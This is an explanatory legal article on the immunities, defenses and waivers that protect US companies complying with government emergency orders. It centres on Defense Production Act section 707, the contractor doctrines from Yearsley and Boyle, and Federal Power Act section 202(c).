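# Immunity for private compliance with government emergency orders in US law

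## What a company risks when it obeys an emergency order

Several federal statutes let the US government issue emergency orders, which are binding instructions given to private companies in urgent circumstances, usually without a prior hearing. On March 27, 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, President Trump used one of these statutes, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to compel the carmaker General Motors to build ventilators. *Defending the Producers* (Class and Greenspoon, 2020) examines what happens if such a company makes a defective machine, or delivers late to its ordinary customers because the government's order came first. It concludes that the Act resolved the risk from late deliveries but left the risk from defective machines largely unsettled.

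An emergency order does not by itself cancel the obligations a company already has. The company may owe deliveries under a contract, and it must follow state and federal law and take reasonable care not to hurt people. When the order requires something that one of these obligations forbids, the company must break either the order or the obligation. It may have only hours to choose, and a court may examine the choice years later. Liability protection is any rule that spares the company the legal consequences of obeying. US law has no single rule of this kind. Judges have created partial protections, mostly for contracts and for companies that work for the government, and Congress has added statutes for particular emergencies.

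### Who can sue, and for what

The most predictable risk is a claim for contract damages. During the Vietnam War, the manufacturer McDonnell Douglas delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines because it had to fill government orders first, and the airline sued for its losses. A company can also face tort claims, which seek compensation for civil wrongs such as negligence and can come from people who have no contract with it. Veterans of the same war sued the makers of Agent Orange, a defoliant the companies had supplied to the military. Class and Greenspoon treat these two disputes as the leading examples of what can happen when a company produces under government priorities.

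Regulators can also impose fines or withdraw a license, even where nobody has suffered a loss. In the Second World War, a dairy that sold milk to the Army argued that Pennsylvania's price rules could not apply to those sales. It lost because Congress could have lifted the state's rules for military purchases, as the Supreme Court majority recalled in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), but had not done so. The dairy had a contract and no order to ignore the price rules, so its case was weaker than that of a company acting under compulsion. The decision still shows that courts start from the position that federal work alone does not exempt a company from state rules.

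Some statutes also let private people sue to enforce them. Environmental laws are the best-known example, and lawyers call these cases citizen suits. In a recent case, detainees at an immigration detention facility in Aurora, Colorado, sued the GEO Group, which runs the facility under a federal contract, alleging that it had violated a federal ban on forced labor. GEO responded that the government had directed the work policies. The Supreme Court ruled on that argument in *GEO Group v. Menocal* on February 25, 2026 (full opinion on FindLaw).

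A company can prepare for some of these risks better than others. It can agree with its customers in advance on who bears the risk of a government order, but it cannot do so with a state agency or with a stranger whom its product later injures. The injured person may have no one else to sue, because sovereign immunity bars suits against the federal government unless Congress has consented to them. Winston Hencely, the injured soldier in the Supreme Court case that bears his name, could not sue the United States and sued its contractor instead.

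### The forms protection can take

An immunity bars a claim regardless of its merits. A defense is a reason the company is not liable, which it has to raise and prove in the lawsuit. In the *GEO* opinion on FindLaw, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a party with a defense argues that it did nothing wrong, while a party with an immunity does not need to argue this because it has an "entitlement not to stand trial." The difference is partly financial. A company can usually appeal at once if a trial judge wrongly rejects its immunity, but if the judge wrongly rejects a defense, the company normally has to go through the exchange of evidence and the trial, paying its lawyers throughout, before a higher court will review the mistake.

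Other forms of protection do not address whether the company was at fault. Under a waiver of a regulatory violation, conduct that would ordinarily break a rule, such as exceeding a pollution limit, does not count as a violation, so neither the regulator nor a private plaintiff can enforce the rule against it. A neighbor who falls ill may still have a tort claim, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the waiver. Under preemption, which rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, federal law displaces state law. In the simplest case, a company cannot follow both a federal directive and a state directive, and the state directive gives way. Preemption does not block a claim under a federal statute.

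With indemnity, the claims go ahead and the company pays, but the government repays it. An official with the authority to promise this must have done so. Hercules, one of the makers of Agent Orange, asked the United States to cover the cost of defending and settling the veterans' claims, arguing that the government had implicitly agreed to do so by compelling production. Class and Greenspoon explain that the Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1996, partly because Congress had already set detailed procedures for granting indemnity, and an implied promise would have made them pointless.

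### An order without legal authority: *Little v. Barreme*

For a company that has obeyed an order when no special statute applies, the oldest case on legal protection is discouraging. In February 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Congress authorized the president to have American ships stopped and seized if they were sailing to a French port. The administration then instructed its naval captains to look out for American vessels "bound to or from French ports", according to the case report on Justia. The statute did not mention ships coming from French ports.

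In December 1799 Captain Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish*, a Danish vessel returning from Jérémie, a port on Hispaniola, with a cargo of coffee. The trial judge returned the ship but refused damages because Little had good reason to suspect it was American (the master spoke English like an American and had long worked on American ships). An appeals court awarded the owner $8,504, and the Supreme Court upheld the award in 1804.

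Chief Justice John Marshall concluded that the instructions "cannot change the nature of the transaction" or legalize what would otherwise have been "a plain trespass." He wrote that he had at first thought the order might excuse the officer from paying for the seizure, even though it could not create a right to seize the ship, and that the owner could then take his claim to the government that had given the order. His colleagues changed his mind. Marshall accepted that the administration's reading of the statute was more practical, since a ban on trade was easy to evade if the navy could seize only ships bound for a French port. But neither that reading nor Little's reasonable suspicion about the ship excused him, because the statute gave him no power to seize even an American vessel on the high seas if it was coming from a French port.

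Little was a naval officer, and federal officials have since gained legal protections of their own, but the principle still applies to people without them. The Supreme Court cited the case again in April 2026 as evidence that people acting on the government's behalf in wartime have always been open to suit. An order protects a company that obeys it only to the extent that the law authorizes the order, and a company that receives an urgent order is badly placed to judge that. Marshall first thought that the government that gave the order should bear the loss. He abandoned that view, but it is close to what companies have been asking of Congress ever since.

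### Excuses in contract law

Contract law gives more protection to a company that obeys an order. Its general rule of impracticability releases a party from a promise when an event makes performance unreasonably difficult and both sides had assumed that no such event would occur. Section 264 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of case law that courts often follow though it is not legislation, applies this rule to government action. If complying with a domestic or foreign governmental regulation or order makes performance impracticable, the regulation or order counts as "an event the non-occurrence of which was a basic assumption" of the contract, so the company does not have to prove separately what the parties had assumed. It must still show that the order, rather than some difficulty of its own, made performance impracticable.

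McIntyre (2020), a lawyer at Reed Smith, illustrates the rule with *Organizacion JD v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government had ordered the seizure of more than $12 million in wire transfers that it suspected of being drug money. The owners sued two agencies, as well as two banks for failing to carry out the transfers. The federal appeals court in New York held that the banks had not broken any contract, because the seizure orders had made performance impossible. McIntyre cautions that the excuse assumes the parties had little or no reason to expect the government to intervene, and that a company can lose the excuse by raising it too late in a lawsuit.

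Section 2-615 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states adopt as their own law, governs sales of goods. A seller who delivers late, or fails to deliver, does not breach the contract if performance has become impracticable through "compliance in good faith with any applicable foreign or domestic governmental regulation or order ...". This reverses the result in *Little* for one kind of claim. The official comments, which appear beside the text in the New Mexico Statutes' *Excuse by failure of presupposed conditions* (2018), explain that the test is whether the seller honestly believed the order was valid, and that the best evidence of that belief is that businesses in general accepted the order as binding.

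If the order takes away only part of the seller's capacity, a seller who claims the excuse must divide what is left among its customers in a "fair and reasonable" way and promptly notify them of the delay and of the share each can expect. The excuse does not cover a risk that the seller agreed to carry, or one so obvious when the parties signed that they must have accounted for it in the price. Under the comments, a party who causes the government's action, or "colludes in inducing" it, acts in bad faith and loses the excuse. This rule clearly covers a seller who arranges an order to escape a bad bargain, but it is less clear how it would apply to a company that rightly reports a danger to the authorities and receives an order in response.

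The chief weakness of section 2-615 is that it covers only sales of goods. It applies to a "seller" under a "contract for sale", and it is part of Article 2 of the Code, which deals with goods. New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Excuse by Failure of Presupposed Conditions*, has the same wording. A similar provision, the New York State Senate's *Excused Performance*, gives the same kind of excuse to companies that lease goods out. A company that sells services has neither excuse and must rely on section 264 and the case law, and section 264 has no equivalent of the Code's words about invalid orders.

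Most large companies do not rely on these default rules. Their contracts include a force majeure clause, which lists events such as war, flood or acts of government and states what happens to each side's duties if one occurs. In *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse*, Johnston (2025) reviewed pandemic cases in which businesses argued that shutdown orders had released them from their contracts. Courts almost never agreed on the basis of impossibility, impracticability or frustration (the doctrine for contracts that have lost their purpose). When a business did win, it won under a force majeure clause, and judges read narrowly both which events those clauses covered and which duties they excused.

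Johnston thinks the courts were right. He argues that a contract is valuable because it removes uncertainty about the future, and every broad, unpredictable excuse restores some of that uncertainty. If the law excuses no one by default, a company that wants an excuse has to ask for it and pay for it, which warns the other side to prepare. He would also have a force majeure clause replace the default excuses altogether, so that a company whose clause omits government orders could not claim impracticability instead. Several scholars he criticizes hold that the shutdowns were so far outside what anyone had planned for that enforcing the old terms made little sense. In 1977, Richard Posner and Andrew Rosenfield proposed that courts ask which party was better able to prevent the loss or insure against it. Johnston replies that no court has ever applied their test.

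His findings should be applied with care to emergency orders in general. The typical case in his study concerned a shop or restaurant that stopped paying rent after an order closed the business but did not forbid the tenant from paying. A company ordered not to do what it promised is much closer to the banks in *Organizacion JD*, and its prospects are probably a good deal better than the pandemic cases suggest. Those cases better reflect the prospects of the company's customers and suppliers further down the line, for whom the order has made a contract pointless or ruinous but not impossible to perform.

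In any event, an excuse in contract law only answers the other party to the contract. It is no reply to an injured stranger.

### Two doctrines for government contractors

Against tort claims, judges have developed two doctrines, both for companies that do the government's work. The older comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The government had hired a construction company to build dikes in the Missouri River, and the dikes, as everyone expected, redirected the current and washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The family sued the builder. The Supreme Court held that the builder was not liable, and its reasoning gives the doctrine two elements:

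1. The government validly conferred the authority to do the work.
2. The contractor did not exceed that authority.

For decades many contractors described the protection under *Yearsley* as "derivative sovereign immunity", meaning that the government's own immunity passed to those it hired. GEO made that argument in the Colorado case, which concerned two policies. One required detainees to clean the common areas without pay, with penalties of up to 72 hours in solitary confinement for refusing. The other paid detainees $1 a day for work such as cooking and laundry. The trial judge rejected the *Yearsley* argument after finding that the contract did not direct GEO to adopt these policies. GEO wanted to appeal immediately, which it could do only if *Yearsley* gave it an immunity.

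All nine justices ruled against GEO. Kagan's opinion, on FindLaw, reasons that a contractor satisfies the two elements by showing that it acted under a lawful authorization and stayed within it, which means it obeyed the law. The protection is therefore a defense rather than an immunity, because an immunity can shelter unlawful conduct. Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but thought the test too simple, because courts treat the qualified immunity that protects officials as an immunity even though it often depends on whether the official broke the law. He would have asked whether an early appeal was needed to protect some important public interest, and he found none.

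The ruling does not reduce what a company can win under *Yearsley*, but it raises the cost of winning and changes the position of a company considering settlement. The sums can be large. GEO had to pay more than $23 million in a similar case in Washington state, according to *Supreme Court rules against private prison firm facing forced-work suit* (Associated Press, 2026).

The second doctrine, often called the government contractor defense, dates from *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in training. His father argued that under state law the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the government's contract required a hatch that opened outward. The manufacturer could not have satisfied both. The Supreme Court held that in a few areas of "uniquely federal" interest, of which military procurement is one, federal law displaces state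 law where the two are in significant conflict. For design defects in military equipment it set three conditions, which the Supreme Court restated in *Hencely*:

1. The United States approved precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States of the dangers that the specifications entailed.

The third condition keeps a manufacturer from staying silent about a hazard and then blaming the government. The first condition excludes many products. State law usually applies if the government buys a stock model or if its specifications do not mention the feature that caused the injury. *Boyle* gives the example of an air conditioner for which the government specifies only the cooling capacity. If state law requires a certain safety feature, the manufacturer can include it and still deliver what it promised, so state law does not conflict with the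 contract and the manufacturer is not protected.

*Hencely v. Fluor* arose from a 2016 bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of the Fluor Corporation. He built a bomb there and carried it toward a crowd gathering for a Veterans Day race. Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, stopped him. The explosion killed five people, wounded 17, and left Hencely permanently disabled. The military had required its contractors to hire Afghans and had cleared Nayeb. But it had also required Fluor to escort him around the base, and an Army investigation found that Fluor had left him unsupervised and let him check out tools he did not need. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts dismissed the case, reasoning that federal law displaces all such claims against contractors who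 take part in combat activities under military command.

On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed the conduct the plaintiff complains of. Fluor's alleged conduct was unauthorized and even contrary to its instructions. Thomas noted that Congress could protect contractors more broadly and had done so for some, including those in the atomic weapons testing program. Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, relied on the Constitution's grant of war powers to the federal government alone, not on the lower courts' theory. Alito worried that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for giving Nayeb access to the base, and that a jury applying state law would then judge decisions made in a war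 zone.

Alito's worry is legitimate, and it also applies in civilian emergencies, where a company's best defense may be that the government's order was unwise. But the majority's rule is now the law, and it makes the wording of an order decisive. Suppose the government orders a factory to produce a ventilator to a government-approved design. If a patient claims that the design is dangerous, he is challenging the government's decision, and the factory has a good chance under *Boyle* if it gave the necessary warnings. But if the ventilator failed because the factory skipped its usual tests, the patient is challenging the factory's own decision, because the order specified a result and left the method open, as the contract for the air conditioner did.

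### Why Congress legislates

These doctrines are weakest in the situations that emergencies create. Agencies act fast and sometimes exceed their powers. If they do, a company has no clear protection outside the sale and lease of goods, because *Yearsley* requires valid authority, as *Little* did. Emergency orders also tend to be short, stating what must happen but leaving the details to the company, which remains answerable for them under *Hencely*.

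It is also uncertain whether the contractor doctrines would protect a company that has no contract with the government. Class and Greenspoon argued in 2020 that both doctrines should cover compelled manufacturing if the company meets their conditions. This makes some sense, because a company under compulsion has less choice than one that bid for the work. But *Yearsley* is based on the contractor acting as the government's agent, and a company that merely stops doing something because an official forbids it does not easily fit that description. Such a company could still rely on ordinary preemption if a valid federal order directly contradicts a state law. If the order conflicts with a federal statute, the company would need to show that Congress had allowed the order to override that statute.

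Congress has responded with statutes that differ widely in what they cover. Under section 707 of the Defense Production Act, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under that Act. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy order power plants to run in an emergency, protects a company whose compliance breaks an environmental rule. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services shield those who make, distribute or administer vaccines, drugs and devices in a health emergency from nearly every claim for loss, except in cases of willful misconduct.

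## Orders that are invalid or informal: section 707 of the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to perform some contracts before others, and allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who gets them and for what use. Several departments exercise these powers for the president, mainly by attaching ratings to orders. A supplier must fill an order rated DO before any unrated order if it could not otherwise meet the delivery date, and an order rated DX before one rated DO. A supplier that willfully refuses commits a crime.

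The Act is also used outside wartime. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* lists pandemic supplies, clean energy technologies and domestic mineral production among its recent uses. Whatever its purpose, a rated order takes priority over other customers' orders, and section 707 determines whether a customer whose order is delayed can recover damages from the company.

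### What the words cover

Section 707, codified at 50 U.S.C. § 4557, provides that no person shall be held liable for "damages or penalties" for an act or failure to act that results from complying with a rule, regulation or order issued under the Act.

Damages are compensation a court awards for a loss, and penalties include fines a regulator imposes. Section 707 is not limited to state-law claims, so it can also be a defense to a claim under a federal statute, which preemption cannot be. Antitrust law is an exception. The next section of the Act allows companies to make certain agreements with each other under government supervision, and it states that nothing else in the Act creates an immunity or defense under the antitrust laws. It is also doubtful that section 707 covers remedies other than money. A customer who asks a court to declare a contract at an end is seeking neither damages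 nor a penalty. The loss of a license is harder to classify, because a regulator may withdraw one as a punishment or because the holder no longer qualifies.

The act must result "directly or indirectly" from compliance. A parts maker that puts a military order first complies directly. A manufacturer that delivers late to its own customer because it is waiting for those parts is affected indirectly. Congress seems to have had such indirect effects in mind in 1952, when it struck "his" from the original phrase "his compliance". A company can now rely on someone else's compliance.

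The immunity covers only compliance with an order. A company that uses an order as a pretext for dropping an unprofitable customer is not complying with it, and a company that does more than the order requires has no obvious protection for the excess. It is less clear whether the immunity covers a company's choice of method when the order specifies only a result.

The protection applies even if a court or "other competent authority" later declares the order invalid, so a statute like this would have spared Captain Little from liability. Section 707 is broader than the Uniform Commercial Code's excuse for sellers who obey invalid orders, because it applies to any person and does not mention contracts.

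Even so, the protection for invalid orders has two limits. The declaration of invalidity must come "thereafter", so a company that keeps obeying an order after a court has struck it down cannot count on section 707. The order must also be one "issued pursuant to" the Act. This phrase must include at least some orders that officials wrongly believed the Act allowed, because if it excluded every order that exceeds the Act, the words about invalid orders would protect almost nobody. How wrong the officials can be is an open question. The case for protection is easy when a department misjudged the extent of its power, and difficult when an official had no power under the Act at all.

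Section 707 does not require good faith, so on its face it protects a company that obeyed an order it suspected was unlawful. It also has no exception for gross negligence or willful misconduct, and it provides no compensation. If a government order delays delivery of an airliner, the airline bears the loss. The manufacturer may be worse off too, because the second sentence of section 707 bars it from charging more for rated orders than for comparable work, or imposing different terms on them. A company that fears lawsuits over a product it was compelled to make therefore cannot simply raise its price to cover the risk.

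It is also uncertain whether section 707 is the kind of immunity that allows an early appeal. The sentence bars a court from holding a company liable but does not mention a right to avoid trial. An energy regulation with almost the same wording, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.221.34* (2025), is labeled "Defense against claims for damages." On the other hand, in *GEO*, Justice Kagan classified the *Yearsley* protection as a defense because it depends on lawful authority. Section 707 applies even without lawful authority, so by that reasoning it looks more like an immunity. A company would be prudent to budget for a possible trial.

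Agencies have written their own versions of section 707 into their regulations. The Department of Energy's rules on priorities and allocations protect compliance with the rules themselves "or an official action" (10 CFR 217.90). This wording plainly includes a decision about a single company, whatever the department calls the document. But a department cannot enlarge an immunity that Congress created, so section 217.90 is best understood as the department's view of what the Act already means. That view would help a company resist a penalty from the department itself, but might or might not persuade a judge hearing a customer's claim.

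### What survives if the Act expires

Most of the Act's provisions are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed them for months at a time. As of December 5, 2026, those provisions are set to expire on December 11, 2026, under section 2004 of H.R. 6500, a short-term funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

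Section 707 is exempt from the Act's expiry date. The termination clause in the U.S. Code lists it, as section 4557, among the exceptions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) confirms the exemption. A company sued by a customer in 2028 over a delivery that a rated order delayed in 2026 can still rely on section 707, even if Congress has let Title I lapse in the meantime.

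If an order were issued while the Act's temporary powers had lapsed, section 707's protection would still be in force, but the power to give the order would not. The company would have to argue that the order was nevertheless "issued pursuant to" the Act. The temporary powers lapsed on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not restore them until November. *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone, points to another clause, under which the end of the Act's powers does not prevent anyone from carrying out a contract already made under it. Companies with existing rated work were therefore in a stronger legal position than those receiving new orders. After an earlier lapse, in 1990 and 1991, Congress made its renewal retroactive (Congressional Research Service 2025). That helped companies that had obeyed orders during the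 gap, but they could not have known in advance that Congress would do this.

Another renewal could come in the next few days. The annual defense bill included an extension in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, Senate leaders took a first step toward combining this year's defense bill with a stopgap funding measure (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). A separate bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the temporary powers by five years and attach new conditions to Title I.

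### Informal pressure: *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*

Officials in a hurry often press companies by telephone before sending anything in writing. The leading case on section 707 concerns whether a company that gives in to such informal pressure has obeyed an order.

In 1965, Eastern Air Lines began ordering nearly 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft for a total of about half a billion dollars. Douglas delivered 90 of them late, by an average of 80 days. It ran out of cash and merged with McDonnell in 1967. Eastern sued the merged company in 1970 and won a judgment of about $24.6 million after a trial of four and a half months.

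McDonnell Douglas blamed the Vietnam War. Airliners and military aircraft carried the same DO rating, so neither formally had priority. If airliner production held up a military order, the Defense Department could apply for a DX rating, but that took weeks. By the end of 1965 it had so many urgent orders that it asked for commercial aircraft to lose their rating. The aviation industry protested, because the rating guaranteed its access to scarce materials. The department withdrew its request but insisted in return that manufacturers put particular military orders first, case by case and without formal ratings. In a July 1966 letter, Farris Bryant, director of the Office of Emergency Planning, called this arrangement a "voluntary agreement" and said he was asking the Secretary of Commerce to use his compulsory powers wherever necessary to make sure it worked.

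Douglas's suppliers did not think they had much choice. Officials had told individual firms that a formal directive would follow if they resisted an informal request. Pratt & Whitney, the only company making engines for Douglas, accepted the military's demands to keep the rating on its commercial orders. Gerald Lynch, who ran one of the two firms that made the landing gear, testified that serving Douglas first would have been in his firm's economic interest. He had put military orders ahead because he believed the Act required it.

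The trial judge kept evidence of this informal pressure, known as "jawboning", from the jury because he thought only written orders issued in strict compliance with the regulations could excuse a delay. The planes were late by a total of 7,426 days, and the jury found none of that delay excusable.

The federal appeals court in New Orleans ordered a new trial. Judge Ainsworth (1976) held in *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* that the government's pressure was an "order" within section 707. The Act does not define the word, and courts had read similar statutes from the First World War to include informal demands. One court had accepted that an order could take "the form and terms of polite request." At the 1950 hearings on the Act, the Secretary of Commerce had told Congress that the government would try persuasion first and hold its compulsory powers in reserve as a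 "big stick."

Ainsworth also thought that Eastern's reading would produce absurd results. A supplier would be protected if it obeyed an unlawful order that was correctly drafted, but liable if it gave in to an informal demand that the government had full power to enforce. Suppliers would therefore refuse to help until they received a formal order, and those that cooperated most readily would face the greatest risk of liability.

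The ruling is generous, but there are limits to how far a company can rely on it. The court had a second, independent ground for its decision, because it held that the excuse clause in Eastern's contracts also covered these delays. It excused only delays "proximately resulting" from the government's policy, a stricter test than the statute's "directly or indirectly". A new jury would still have had to separate those delays from any that Douglas had caused by bad management, as Eastern alleged. The officials behind the pressure also had the power to carry out their threats; without that power, their words would have been a request. Bryant could have removed the rating from commercial aircraft, and the Commerce Department official who administered the program could have issued a directive at once.

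### Encouragement without an order: the meatpacking cases

On April 28, 2020, when COVID-19 was closing slaughterhouses across the country, President Trump signed an executive order on meat and poultry under the Defense Production Act. Earlier that day he had told reporters that it would solve the companies' liability problems. The order transferred the president's Title I powers over the food supply to the Secretary of Agriculture and directed him to take appropriate action to keep plants running in line with federal health guidance. It contained no instructions to the companies.

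The families of workers at a Tyson Foods pork plant in Waterloo, Iowa, who had died of COVID-19 sued Tyson in state court, alleging that it had failed to protect the workers and had misled them about the danger. Tyson moved the cases to federal court under a statute that allows this when a defendant was acting under a federal officer. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), the federal appeals court in St. Louis sent them back. The workers had fallen ill before the executive order, and Tyson relied mainly on earlier events. The government had classified food production as critical infrastructure, and federal officials had been in regular contact with the industry and had urged it to keep operating. The court held that a company does not work under a federal officer's direction merely because its industry is vital to the country and officials encourage it. In 2022 the appeals court in New Orleans,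 which had also decided *Eastern*, reached the same conclusion about Tyson plants in Texas in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods*.

Both decisions settled only which court should hear the case and did not interpret section 707. To move a case to federal court, Tyson had to show that it was helping a federal officer carry out the officer's own duties. Under section 707, a company has to show that it complied with an order, which it can do without helping an officer in that way. A company that fails to move its case to federal court can still raise section 707 before a state judge.

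The contrast with *Eastern* still helps show when government pressure becomes an order. The military's demands on Douglas's suppliers concerned particular products, and officials backed them with a specific threat. On the evidence in *Buljic*, Tyson had received encouragement that applied to a whole sector. Lynch had also acted against his firm's commercial interest, which made his account of compulsion easier to believe. Officials who urge a meatpacker to stay open are urging it to carry on its normal business, so it will have more trouble proving that it stayed open because of them.

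Even a binding order to keep a plant open would not have been a defense to everything the families alleged. If an order requires a plant to follow health guidance, a company that ignores the guidance is not complying with the order. The cautious course for a company that receives an urgent call is to ask for a written order that cites the Act and describes what the company must do. Ainsworth hoped to discourage this hesitation, but after the Tyson cases it is hard to advise anything else.

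### Displaced customers or injured strangers?

Eastern's claim was for late aircraft and involved no injuries. The most important unsettled question about section 707 is whether it also protects a company from claims by people injured by a product that the government compelled it to make. When Hercules sought repayment of its Agent Orange costs, the federal government urged the Supreme Court to read section 707 as barring only claims by customers whose orders had been displaced by government work. The Court did not decide the point.

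Few courts have interpreted section 707 in the 76 years since Congress enacted it. In *Eastern*, Ainsworth cited one earlier decision of his own court on the section and otherwise relied mostly on cases about older wartime statutes. His opinion binds federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, which belonged to the same circuit at the time. Judges elsewhere can disagree with it.

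The earlier decision, from 1955, favors the government's position. It described section 707, apart from its protection for obeying invalid orders, as "simply declaratory of the common law" on impossibility. That doctrine is a defense only against claims by the other party to a contract. The rest of section 707 also supports the government's position, since its second sentence is about how companies treat rated orders in their dealings with customers.

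The statute's lack of an exception for misconduct may be an even better argument for reading it narrowly. The omission does little harm if the statute covers only late deliveries, because a customer whose order the government has displaced suffers much the same loss whatever the supplier's state of mind. If the statute also covers injuries, a company that knowingly shipped dangerous ventilators could claim protection as long as the government had ordered it to make ventilators. Congress would probably have said so more clearly if it had intended that result.

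A manufacturer would first argue from the text that section 707 covers more than claims by displaced customers. The section applies to "any act or failure to act" and to "damages" of every kind, and it does not mention customers or contracts. The reference to penalties suggests that Congress was thinking of other claimants too, since a displaced customer does not impose fines, although contracts sometimes use the word for sums due on late delivery. The antitrust exclusion also weakens the government's position, because Congress had less reason to add that the Act gave no protection under the antitrust laws if it protected companies only from displaced customers. Fairness also favors the manufacturer, which could not refuse the work or charge extra for the danger and may have known much less about the product than a company that chose to make it.

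The most defensible reading lies between these positions. It is based on the word "compliance" and would protect a company only if the order required the thing that caused the harm. Section 707 would then cover a dangerous design that the government had prescribed, but not careless assembly. The Supreme Court drew a similar line for contractors in *Hencely*, though a company could invoke section 707 without a government contract.

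The difficult cases are those in which the order makes carelessness likely. Suppose the government demands several thousand ventilators within a month, and the factory can meet the deadline only by skipping tests it normally performs. *Boyle* gives the factory little help, because the government approved no specification that omitted the tests. The factory could reasonably argue under section 707 that the omission resulted "indirectly" from compliance. The injured patient would reply that the order required working ventilators. No appellate court has chosen between these arguments.

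## A protection limited to one body of law: grid orders under section 202(c)

Congress wrote only "damages or penalties" in section 707, which leaves room for argument about whose claims it bars. Congress was more specific in section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Secretary of Energy order a power plant to run in an emergency. Since 2015, section 202(c) has protected a company that breaks an environmental rule by obeying such an order, but it does not protect the company from liability under any other body of law.

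### What the Secretary can order, and when

The power dates from 1935. The Secretary can use it in wartime, or after finding that an emergency exists because demand for electricity has suddenly risen, because electricity, equipment, fuel or water is in short supply, or because of "other causes." Without first having to give notice or hold a hearing, the Secretary can then require temporary connections between facilities, and whatever generation or transmission he judges will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest.

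The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) concludes that section 202(c) covers almost any temporary change in how the electricity system operates. Most orders have required plants to run or connected separate parts of the grid, but one in May 2025 required Puerto Rico's utility to clear vegetation around its power lines. None of the orders on the Energy Department's website, which go back to 2000, tested whether the Energy Secretary can make a generator cut its output.

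Between 2000 and October 1, 2026, the department used the power in response to 39 events, 23 of them caused by weather. It usually acted at the request of a grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region and tells plants when to run. The shortest order that the Congressional Research Service found covered four hours on each of two days during a Texas heat wave in September 2023. It allowed 17 generating units to exceed limits on pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and mercury if the grid needed their power. The longest series of orders kept two coal-fired units in Virginia available from June 2017 to March 2019, while a transmission project was under construction.

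### Ordered to run, then fined: the Mirant cases

Before 2015, an emergency order did not relax a plant's environmental permits. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on an early version of the amendment, *Resolving Environmental and Grid Reliability Conflicts Act of 2012* (House Report 112-586, 2012), describes two disputes involving the company Mirant.

Mirant's Potomac River plant in Virginia supplied central Washington, including the White House and the Capitol. The company shut it down on August 24, 2005, saying it had to comply with orders from Virginia's environmental regulator. The regulator was responding to modeling that showed local pollution above national air quality standards. The District of Columbia's utility regulator asked the Department of Energy to intervene, and on December 20 the department ordered Mirant to restart the plant. It later extended the order.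 In June 2006, with Mirant's consent, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered the company to run the plant in line with the energy order. On February 23, 2007, the plant exceeded a three-hour air quality limit. Virginia issued a notice of violation the following month and later fined Mirant, although two federal agencies had told the company to operate.

Virginia had a respectable legal argument. In November 2005 it had told the Department of Energy that nothing in the Federal Power Act put grid reliability above environmental law, and that the Act expressly preserved state authority over power generation. It added that its air quality plan was federal law as well as state law, because the EPA had approved it. Preemption was therefore a doubtful defense for Mirant, since it displaces only state law.

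The other dispute concerned Mirant's Potrero plant in San Francisco, whose permit allowed it to run 877 hours a year. The Department of Energy had ordered generators to supply California's grid from December 14, 2000, to February 7, 2001, during the state's energy crisis. The grid operator then warned Mirant that it would need Potrero beyond the permit limit in 2001. Mirant obtained approval from the local air quality agency in March and from the EPA in April. The city and several environmental groups brought a citizen suit anyway.

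Potrero supports the amendment less than the committee implied. The alleged violations came after the emergency order had expired, so a law protecting compliance with such orders would not have stopped the lawsuit. The financial evidence was also weak. The Congressional Budget Office, whose cost estimate appears in the same report, relied on the Department of Energy's statement that none of its six emergency orders since 1978 had led anyone to pay penalties. That statement is hard to reconcile with Virginia's fine, unless the department was counting only federal penalties.

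Congress therefore had one clear example of a regulator punishing a company for obeying an emergency order. The stronger argument for the amendment rested on principle. Philip Moeller, a member of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, testified that he and his three colleagues agreed that "[t]he law should not require citizens to violate the law."

### How the amendment works

The U.S. Congress enacted the amendment in 2015 as section 61002 of H.R. 22, a highway funding law. The protection applies if two conditions are met:

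1. A party did something, or failed to do something, that was "necessary to comply" with an order under section 202(c).
2. As a result, it did not comply with a federal, state or local environmental law or regulation.

The conduct then "shall not be considered a violation" of that environmental law. It also cannot subject the company to any requirement, civil or criminal liability, or citizen suit under that law. With this waiver, Mirant would have had a defense against Virginia's fine.

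Most disputes are likely to be about whether an act was "necessary" to comply with the order. Suppose an order requires a coal-fired unit to run from 2 p.m. to 10 p.m., and the unit cannot do so without exceeding its limit for nitrogen oxides. That excess is necessary. If the operators also leave working pollution controls switched off to save money, or keep the unit running until midnight, the order did not require the extra pollution, and ordinary law applies to it. The protection applies only "to the extent" that the act was necessary, so a court can excuse part of an episode and penalize the rest.

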